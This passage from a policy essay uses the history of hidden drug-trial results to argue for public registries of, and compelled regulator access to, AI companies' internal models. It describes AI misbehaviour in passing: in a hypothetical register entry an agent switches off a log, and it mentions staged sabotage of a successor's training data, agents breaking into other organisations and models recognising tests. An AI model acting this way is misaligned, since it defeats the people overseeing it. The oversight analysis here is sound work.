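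Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the missing data and stopped relying on journal articles. Instead, they searched trial registries and regulators' archives and asked the manufacturers for the clinical study reports. Roche released the full reports in 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal BMJ.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) was the new review based on these reports. It found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and that the trials did not settle whether it prevented complications.

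A later Roche-funded analysis also found that symptoms ended about a day sooner. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* explains that the two sides differed over which patients to count. Cochrane counted everyone who had taken the drug, while the Roche-funded analysis also looked separately at people with laboratory-confirmed influenza and found the benefit only in them. Cochrane's figure might be more useful to a doctor who has to prescribe before the test result arrives, and the other to someone who wants to know whether the drug acts against influenza. The two sides still disagreed about plenty once the full reports were available, but they could now use the same trials as evidence.

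In other cases, bad publicity has made companies release data faster. The German institute where McGauran and colleagues work asked Pfizer for its trials of reboxetine, another antidepressant. At least 4,600 patients had taken part, but the institute had usable data on only about 1,600 and said it could not reach a conclusion. Pfizer refused to help at first. After wide publicity it sent most of the reports, and the institute found that the trials had not proved any benefit. Essex Pharma also sent reports it had held back, on mirtazapine, but they did not change the institute's findings on that drug.

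Both companies relented once the institute could name the missing trials. Outsiders would find it harder to embarrass an AI company over a test they had never heard of.

### Who knew about the risks of Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. By late 2000, readers of medical journals could learn that it might harm the heart. Merck had compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, but *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* reports a fivefold increase in the risk of heart attack.

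This trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the researchers who published the results suggested that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not damaged it. In February 2001, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart and circulation problems. The FDA then required only precautions on the label, although scientists were urging it to demand further safety trials, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

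Merck soon had better evidence than its critics. In April 2001 its staff combined two trials of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease and found significantly more deaths among patients on the drug. Both trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. A review of documents that came out in lawsuits, cited by McGauran and colleagues, found that Merck neither gave this analysis to the FDA nor published it promptly. The articles on the two trials reported the numbers of deaths without a test of statistical significance and described the drug as "well tolerated".

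Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that the drug had caused about 100,000 heart attacks in the United States. That figure is rough, but even if the true number were much lower, the delay in withdrawing the drug would have done great harm.

Patients had been taking Vioxx for five years, but ordinary use had not settled whether it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. A doctor with 100 patients on a drug that raised their yearly risk from 1% to 2% would see about one extra heart attack a year and would have little reason to blame the drug. Public use exposes bizarre failures, such as a chatbot that praises someone for stopping their medication, much better than it exposes a higher rate of ordinary ones. A model that put slightly more bugs than usual into its users' code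 could go unnoticed even if it were on sale.

### Lorcainide, a drug that companies did not go on to sell

Paxil, Tamiflu and Vioxx were available to millions of people. Lorcainide is a closer parallel to a withheld model, because its manufacturer dropped it and the evidence about it went unpublished for 13 years.

In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that people who died soon after a heart attack had often developed irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, first. Certain drugs suppressed arrhythmias, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives. Around 1980, the British cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues tested one of these drugs, lorcainide, on 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Hampton later described the trial in his article for the James Lind Library, *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015).

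Within an hour of admission, each patient started a six-week course of either lorcainide or a placebo. The researchers wanted to know whether the drug reduced serious arrhythmias. They thought that about 100 patients would be enough for that, and did not expect to learn anything about deaths from so small a trial. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a paper on statistical methods, gives the detailed figures.

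| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 48 | 47 |
| Severe arrhythmias in week six | 2 of 24 patients measured | 13 of 34 patients measured |
| Deaths by week six | 9 | 1 |

Lorcainide was a success by the measure the researchers had chosen. But they could record the heartbeat only of patients who were still alive and in the trial, so the measure left out anyone the drug had killed.

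If lorcainide had made no difference, each of the ten deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that nine or more would fall in the lorcainide group is roughly that of getting at least nine heads in ten tosses of a coin,

(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11/1,024 ≈ 1%.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* likewise calculates a p-value of 0.01, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Hampton still thinks nobody can know whether the drug or chance was responsible, though in retrospect the drug seems more likely.

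At the time the difference did not particularly worry the researchers. About 10% of the patients had died overall, as they had expected, and the causes of death followed no pattern. They were used to odd results from small trials. They had also not named death as an outcome in advance, and good research practice was to treat any unplanned finding as an idea for a further study. Hampton thinks the lorcainide team may have missed the danger because they kept to their protocol, unlike the Study 329 article, which went wrong by departing from its own.

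That further study never took place. The researchers sent their paper to *The Lancet* and then to two or three cardiology journals, all of which rejected it immediately. The manufacturer abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial. Hampton's team, like the rest of cardiology, moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots.

During the 1980s doctors gave encainide, flecainide and similar drugs to large numbers of heart patients. *Preliminary report* (1989), from the first large trial to test whether these two drugs saved lives, gives death rates of 7.7% on the drugs and 3.0% on placebo after an average of ten months. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that this class of drugs caused about 50,000 early deaths a year in the United States in the 1980s. Such estimates depend on how many people took the drugs and how ill they were, so the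 true number could be much lower.

In 1993 someone on Hampton's team remembered the lorcainide trial during a coffee break. After the leading journals again rejected the paper, the researchers added "publication bias" to the title, and the *International Journal of Cardiology* accepted it. McGauran and colleagues quote them as writing that their results might have provided an "early warning".

We can't know how much good the warning would have done. The researchers had attributed the deaths to chance, and readers in 1981 might have agreed. Ten deaths would not have persuaded many cardiologists to give up a treatment they believed in. But Hampton points out that others were soon combining the results of several trials. A 1988 review of 14 trials of a related drug found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with treatment, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.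 The nine deaths with lorcainide, compared with one without it, would have strengthened such evidence. They might also have led someone planning a trial of flecainide in 1982 to count deaths from the start.

In Hampton's account, journals rejected the paper on the lorcainide trial, but it was eventually published. People sometimes cite the trial as a case of a company burying bad news. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* lists it among the consequences of selective reporting and says that nobody ever published it, but Hampton's account supports neither point. Industry may still have had a large influence on this field in other ways. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the wider history of these heart drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias.

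For AI, an innocent failure to publish is more worrying than deliberate concealment. A company might train a research model, see it do something strange in a few tests, put that down to chance and replace the model a month later with a better one. Staff would have no reason to write up the failure of a model that no longer mattered to them, even though other companies were training models by similar methods and selling them.

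The lorcainide results became public because hospital doctors had them as well as the manufacturer. Hampton's team could choose when to publish, and did so 13 years later without asking a company for permission. At an AI company, the people who see a withheld model fail are mostly employees. Invited evaluators are the nearest equivalent to Hampton's team, but most have so far accepted terms that let the company remove information from their reports.

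### Where drugs and AI models differ

Doctors and patients could see the effects of Paxil and Vioxx even while the companies kept some of the trial data private. They often missed the harm, but researchers could still study people who had taken the drugs. A withheld AI model may have neither published data nor outside users, which would leave independent researchers with less to study than they had in medicine.

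A drug that nobody sells stops affecting people, but a company may keep using a withheld AI model internally every day. Lorcainide could hurt nobody after its maker abandoned it, and the later deaths came from other drugs.

McGauran and colleagues mention a much older case that more closely resembles an AI system that is never sold. In the 17th century the Chamberlen family, who attended women in childbirth, invented the obstetrical forceps. They used the forceps in their own practice but kept them secret for three generations for commercial reasons. Women and babies died who might have lived if other practitioners had had the instrument. However, the family's patients were outsiders, and witnesses saw whether they lived or died, which is not true of experiments in a data centre.

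AI companies have a better argument for secrecy than drug companies had. Publishing the deaths in a drug trial does not help anyone make a more dangerous drug, but the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment might have helped competitors speed up their research. The history of drug trials is a strong reason to distrust a company's own selection of evidence, but it does not show that every AI test result should be public.

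Evidence about AI models is also harder to interpret than evidence from drug trials. Two researchers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone, whereas they would agree on what counts as a death. A model, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is being tested, so even complete and honest results can mislead.

Researchers can repeat an AI experiment exactly, which is a considerable advantage over drug trials. Hampton could not have rerun the lorcainide trial without risking more lives. If a company keeps the snapshot of a model that behaved strangely, along with the tools and instructions it had at the time, an investigator can run the same test a thousand times in a sealed environment to find out whether the first result was chance. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its test of Mythos 5 in much the same way.

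## Trial registries as a model for AI

Investigators can ask a company to repeat a test only if they know the test took place. In medicine, they can often find out from a trial registry, a public list where sponsors record a clinical trial and its planned measurements before the first patient takes part.

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry and the largest in the world, describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part and where. It also names the primary outcome and any secondary ones. Sponsors can amend an entry, but the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

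If a trial was due to end two years ago and its registry entry has no results, anyone can see that they are missing. If an article features an outcome that is not in the entry, the researchers probably chose it later. Readers of the 2001 article on Study 329 had no such entry to check, and only people with access to the company's own files could establish that the favourable measurements were not in the protocol.

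Anyone can make these checks without a sponsor's permission. The Bennett Institute, a research group at Oxford, runs a website called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* that uses registry data to list overdue trials and rank sponsors. The institute says it does this because the FDA does not publicly track who complies.

### How registration became a duty

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). Sim and Detmer (2005) described compliance with such laws as incomplete in *Beyond Trial Registration*, written after the Paxil and Vioxx scandals.

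From 2005, the leading committee of medical journal editors let its member journals publish a trial only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling any patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. This gave researchers who wanted to publish in those journals a reason to register even when no law applied. Many still registered late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

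In 2007 Congress also required sponsors to post results on the registry within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. At first the requirement applied only if the FDA had approved every product in the trial for at least one use, so a company that gave up on a drug could keep the results to itself. A rule in force since 2017 removed that exception. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that sponsors must now report results, good or bad, whether or not the product reaches the market.

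Lorcainide illustrates why the 2017 rule matters for systems that nobody sells. Its maker dropped the drug and journals rejected the paper, so the trial results went unpublished for 13 years. If a similar trial came under today's US rule, the sponsor would have to post its results on the public registry even if every journal rejected the paper. An AI register that covered only models on sale would repeat the mistake of the 2007 law, which required results only for approved products.

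The rule lets sponsors of unapproved products ask for a time-limited delay, and it exempts Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. A similar exemption for early AI research could be dangerous, since a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### What registration changed

Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, but all 25 later trials had. Of the early trials, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

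Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

But every early trial was unregistered and every later one registered, so this comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. The institute became more closely involved in running its trials. Ordinary heart care also improved, which makes the extra benefit of a new treatment harder to detect. Many of the early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. This is probably not the main explanation, since by a rough sorting of the paper's list, 7 of the 14 early trials that counted deaths or serious illness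 found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. It seems likely to have contributed, but these trials can't show how much.

Registration does not stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the original protocols or registry entries. They accepted any change that the article declared, but still found discrepancies in 58 of the trials. The researchers running the trials had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without telling readers that they were new.

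The COMPare team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare switched outcomes. The registry let a small team document the switching in one to seven hours per trial, but most of the people who could have corrected the record chose not to. An AI register would need someone with a duty to act on discrepancies.

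The duty to report results has had a similarly mixed record. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%. Companies did better than other sponsors, and the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few.

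More recent figures are only a little better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, and on 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It counted trials differently from DeVito and colleagues, so the difference between the two figures does not prove that reporting has improved. In Europe, where a newer law took effect in 2022, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that results were due for 234 trials. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published nothing substantive for the other 98. According to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026), the failures included summaries with no data on the primary outcome and summaries with the data redacted, which a regulator who only counted uploaded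 files would have missed.

Weak enforcement is an obvious possible reason that trial results go unreported. US law allows fines of about $10,000 a day, but as of mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings from the agency since 2013. When a campaign group petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its warnings but refused to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

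The head of the FDA accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most sponsors have simply missed a deadline, lost the responsible employee or gone out of business. Both probably happen. Forgetfulness could be even more common at AI companies because they replace their models so quickly.

Even a poorly enforced registry has made a lot of evidence public. Sponsors reported results for nearly two thirds of the trials in the 2019 count, and DeVito and colleagues note that the registry is often the only place where a trial's results appear.

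### An entry for an imaginary model

The closest thing to a template for an AI register is a paper that Charnock and colleagues presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It proposes what companies should disclose about internal deployments. The proposal would cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems, whether or not the company also sells it. This standard is clearer than California's "extensive" use, because a model that twenty researchers use to plan the next training run would plainly count.

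The proposal has questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Companies that find the full list too much would start with four:

- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- which worrying behaviour the company looks for, and how it would respond
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

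A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

A report of this kind describes models already in use. A register would also record what the company plans to test, before it knows the results. It would need to include the number of models in internal use, which Charnock and colleagues considered including but gave a lower priority. Without that number, readers can't tell whether an entry is missing.

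Suppose a company trains Model K for its own AI research and never intends to sell it. Its entry might develop as follows.

| Date | What the company records | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January, before training | Purpose, computing power, the older models that will help to build K, and the planned tests | A number for the training run, its general purpose and the names of the tests |
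| 1 March, before testing | Pass marks. Main test: monitors must catch at least 990 of 1,000 staged attempts to corrupt a successor's training data. Second test: no break-ins in 3,000 runs of impossible tasks | The pass marks, without details of the staged attempts |
| 15 March, first results | Monitors caught 962 attempts; no break-ins | Both results |
| 22 March, internal use starts | 40 researchers have access; agents work alone for up to a day; people review every change to training code, because K failed the main test | The same in general terms |
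| 19 April, major change | K has had more training and can now start its own experiments. New results: monitors caught 991 attempts; two break-ins | The type of change and both results |
| 6 May, incident | An agent switched off a log for three hours, and staff noticed two days later | A short description |
| 20 June, regular report | Answers to the questions on usage, safeguards and governance | A summary |
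| 30 August, end of use | Which later models K helped to build, and where the company keeps its snapshots | The date and the names of any models on sale |

Suppose the company also publishes a risk report in June, which truthfully states that K passes its main safety test and has the company's best score so far on an honesty benchmark. Someone who looked up the registry entry would find that K failed the main test at first, that it now fails the second one, and that the honesty benchmark was not among the planned tests.

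Pass marks for an AI model are harder to set in advance than the outcome measures of a clinical trial. Early in development, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Once staff have tried early versions, they can guess which marks it will meet. One solution would be to carry over the previous model's marks and require the company to explain any change.

The deadlines would also have to be much shorter than in medicine. If the company had a year to report, as drug sponsors do, it might not publish K's results until long after K was out of use. The company could still report less about minor models. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that risk reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. A register could accept a few lines on each of the others, so that their results would not go unpublished for years, as lorcainide's did.

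### Models that keep changing

Patients in a drug trial normally take the same drug throughout, whereas Model K might change every week. Registries can handle some change, because they keep dated versions. The harder problem is deciding which changes call for new tests. Charnock and colleagues discuss one proposal, under which a company would update its report when a change undermines the report's safety argument, and would write more after a big jump in capability than after a small one. This would save a lot of paperwork, but the company would decide which changes require an update. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

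Frequent testing gives a company more chances to pick a good result. Suppose a model passes a noisy test only one time in five. If the company runs the test every week for 13 weeks, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8^13 ≈ 0.945.

A company that had to report only one attempt could therefore nearly always report a pass. It could also test many versions of the model and report only the best, as Meta did with 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. Model K's entry would therefore cover the training run, and the company would have to list every version it tested and every attempt. Software could record most of this automatically.

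### A reason to register

Drug companies want to publish in leading journals and get permission to sell their drugs, and unregistered trials put both at risk. A company that keeps Model K to itself needs neither journal articles nor permission to sell. The American and European figures suggest that many trial sponsors ignore a legal duty when nobody enforces it.

AI companies might comply more often than drug sponsors, since there are only a handful of leading ones and, in medicine, experienced sponsors complied most often. Fines on the American scale would add little pressure, because a year's delay at $10,000 a day would cost $3.65 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

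The models a company does sell may offer a better way to enforce registration. Model K might write code for a commercial model, produce its training data or be the model it is distilled from. A law could forbid the sale of any model unless every internal model that helped to build it had a complete registry entry. The company would then have a commercial reason to complete K's entry, much as a drug company has one to register its trials. Lawmakers would have to define "helped to build", and the rule would not apply to a company that had stopped selling models.

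Journals might help a little. Companies like to announce what their unreleased models have achieved, and a mathematics journal could ask for the registry entry of any model used to produce a proof, including how many problems the model had attempted. But Anthropic's mathematician published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as code, without a paper, so journals have much less power here than in medicine.

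### What an entry gives away

Competitors would read the register too. Charnock and colleagues warn that an entry could reveal a new training run well before release, and that rivals could speed up their own AI research if they learned that a company was moving computing power to internal use. They propose publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators, with a short delay before the public learns which model family an internal model belongs to.

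Trial registries involve similar compromises. The US registry does not reveal whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, because that is commercially confidential. But such exceptions can grow. Some sponsors have redacted full pages in the EU's registry, according to Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals*.

A company could also commit to a plan without revealing it right away. It would publish a cryptographic hash of the entry, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the company released the entry six months later, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text was the original. The company would have to release every entry whose hash it had published. Otherwise it could publish hashes of five different plans and later release only the one that K happened to meet.

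A duty to publish findings could also lead a company to avoid examining its own practices closely, a concern that Charnock and colleagues mention. The company might register only a few easy tests. A regulator could require a minimum set of tests, but would need to know enough about the models to choose them well.

### False entries and missing ones

If Model K's monitors had caught 940 staged attempts in April and the company entered 991, nobody could tell from the register. The FDA can act against sponsors who knowingly submit false information, but somebody has to discover the falsehood first. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't confirm a company's report without access to the model and the systems around it. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them.

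That seems fair for an invented number, because several employees would have to keep quiet about it. It is less reassuring when the facts are open to interpretation, as with the harms in Study 329. Staff could honestly blame K's interference with the log on a software fault and record no incident.

A company could also leave a model off the register. Patients and doctors can look up a trial they took part in, but hardly anyone outside the company would know that Model K existed. A register would at least make it easier for staff to speak up, because they could report K's missing entry as a clear breach of the law without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

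## Compelled access and copies held by a regulator

If Model K's developer enters a false result in the register, only someone with access to the model or its records can prove it. A company that has lied is unlikely to grant that access voluntarily, so a reliable check requires the legal power to compel it.

Lawmakers could compel access in three ways. They could let a regulator inspect the model on the company's own computers. They could make the company hand over a full copy, including the weights, for the regulator to keep and test as it likes. Or they could give outside researchers a right to study the model or the company's records. With an inspection or a held copy, officials learn a great deal but may tell the public very little. Outside researchers can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they need approval to get access.

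### What drug regulators hold and what they publish

The FDA's archive of trial data is the closest thing in medicine to a regulator-held copy. A company that wants to sell a drug sends the agency its clinical study reports and the underlying measurements for each patient. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and check whether the result holds under other reasonable methods. Inspectors visit some of the trial hospitals to compare the data with patients' records.

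The FDA holds trial data from many companies and can combine them. In 2004 it pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents, with more than 4,400 patients. Companies had labelled suicidal behaviour in different ways, so the agency had outside experts reclassify the events without knowing who had taken a drug. About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, though none had killed themselves. The FDA then required its strongest warning. No single manufacturer could have done this analysis, because each had only its own trials.

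However, the FDA was slow to share a similar conclusion that one of its reviewers, Andrew Mosholder, had reached months earlier. Managers doubted the data and kept him from presenting his conclusion at a public meeting that February.

The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed, but not the patient-level data. For a long time it published almost nothing about drugs it did not approve, so Turner's comparison of journals with FDA files could cover only drugs that had reached the market. In 2025 the agency began to publish its rejection letters, which give its reasons but not the trial reports.

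Regulators in Europe and Canada hold less data than the FDA but publish more of what they have.

| Body | What it normally receives | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Study reports and patient-level data | Its own reviews of approved drugs, and rejection letters |
| European Medicines Agency | Study reports; patient-level data mainly in pilot projects | The companies' study reports, including those for refused or withdrawn applications |
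| Health Canada | Study reports | The companies' study reports after a decision, and older ones on request |
| Yale Open Data Access project | Study reports and patient-level data that companies volunteer | Patient-level data, for researchers with an approved proposal |

The European agency began publishing study reports in 2016. It stopped for nearly all drugs at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in September 2023. When Peter Doshi, one of the researchers behind the new Tamiflu review, asked Health Canada for unpublished trial reports, it insisted on a confidentiality agreement. He sued, and a federal court ruled for him in 2018. Health Canada began routine publication the next year.

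The Yale project shows that a voluntary arrangement can work well when the company gives up control. Its first case was Medtronic's bone-growth product for spinal surgery. Medtronic paid for the review and supplied its data, and Yale chose two university teams to analyse the data separately. In 2013 both teams found that the product had little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft. Johnson & Johnson later gave Yale the final say over who may use its trial data. An AI company could copy the Medtronic review by letting a university choose two teams to examine the same withheld model. But companies have to volunteer, and they have less reason to do so the more they have to hide.

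The FDA had reviewed Roche's trials of Tamiflu years before Cochrane obtained the full reports, and the drug's American label warned that nobody had shown it to prevent serious bacterial complications. Doctors could read the warning but not most of the evidence behind it, and governments stockpiled the drug anyway. If an AI regulator held a copy of every withheld model and published only its verdicts, outside scientists might likewise be unable to examine most of the evidence behind them.

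### A researcher's right under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal claim to online platforms' unpublished data. Before the Act, such access depended on voluntary schemes, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health.

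Applicants must qualify as "vetted researchers", which means belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests, disclosing who funds the work and being able to keep the data secure. They may request only data the project needs, and only to study systemic risks or measures against them. They must also commit to publishing their results, a condition listed in *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, Croatia's regulator. METR's agreements with AI companies, by contrast, let the company remove evidence from what METR publishes.

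A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is based. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the researcher and the project qualify. A regulator elsewhere can make a first assessment but not the final decision.
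3. If the request passes, the regulator sends it to the platform and sets out how the platform must provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The researcher gets access, which the Irish regulator can end if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq notes.

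The design is promising because the company can object but has no veto, but few if any researchers have got far enough for a platform to object. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of seeking data from TikTok. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and two of them had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

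Other applicants had made little more progress. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that nobody had yet obtained data. A Commission official said the process was improving. Officials had met the platforms on 19 May to help move the first requests forward, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The delays had lasted more than six months, though some delay is normal in a new system.

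Researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that people without broad access may not know enough to say precisely what they need. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but the EU's detailed rules (EUR-Lex) do not require the catalogues to be complete. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to get through the application for data.

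Article 40 also has an easier route for data that is already public, but platforms still largely decide which kinds of posts and accounts count as accessible. Researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

A similar right for AI would need a different trigger, because a withheld model will never have 45 million users. The process would also need to be much faster. The TikTok team waited 114 days for a refusal. At the rate of progress estimated from METR's chart, Anthropic's models would gain about nine points in that time, nearly twice their average lead over the company's public models. Approving researchers before they have a particular model in mind would remove most of that wait. A regulator could check their independence and security once a year, then let them apply for access to each new model with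 a short proposal.

### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets officials at the European Commission's AI Office examine a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, themselves. The office usually begins by requesting documents. It may then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a formal demand for access, with reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

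In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the source code and the computers on which the model runs. Evaluators may get everything an employee can see, and the company must not slow them down with technical limits. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, if the integrity or confidentiality of the work requires it. On paper, this is deeper access than any AI company has publicly promised an invited evaluator, and the company has no right to refuse.

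These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million, a large sum even for a frontier developer. The Commission can also order urgent measures before finishing an investigation. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would do little to deter a company that does not plan to sell it.

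The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They stop short of demanding access to a model, so nobody yet knows how well an Article 92 evaluation works.

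The office's small staff could be a serious constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the unit responsible just before enforcement began. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This test of independence is sensible, and stricter than the one METR currently faces. But METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most experience of working inside AI companies, have such contracts. The Commission may have to choose between experts who know the companies well and experts with no ties to them.

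Anyone the Commission appoints must keep business secrets confidential, and the rules on evaluations do not require the Commission to publish the results. An evaluator could therefore find a serious flaw in a withheld model and be unable to tell other scientists about it.

### Whether the Commission can reach a withheld model

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally. A passage in the Act treats such a model as on the market, and so covered, once its developer builds it into a working system, unless the model is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

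The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. According to its *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market can include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. This guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

If the company used Model K to write most of the training data for a chatbot it sells in Europe, the Commission could plausibly call K essential to that product. The company might answer that its staff could have written the data without K, only more slowly. A court would then have to decide whether "essential" means that the company could not have made the product without K, or only that it used K to make it. The Commission's case would be weaker if K only suggested ideas for experiments, and weaker still if K only proved theorems.

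A prototype that never leaves testing is the hardest case and, since the attack on Hugging Face, the most important one. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test. If the lawyers are right, Article 92 would let the Commission examine the models Europeans can already buy and study, but not the prototype that drove the attack.

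The Act could apply even if a company ran K only in the United States, because it covers AI systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* suggests that such output could include research results sent to the company's own staff there. An American developer with a research office in Paris might therefore come under the Act, while a competitor without one might not.

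If the Act does apply, the Commission should at least learn that the model exists. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations of training computation, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If a company wrongly decides the Act does not apply, the Commission would have to rely on tips. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

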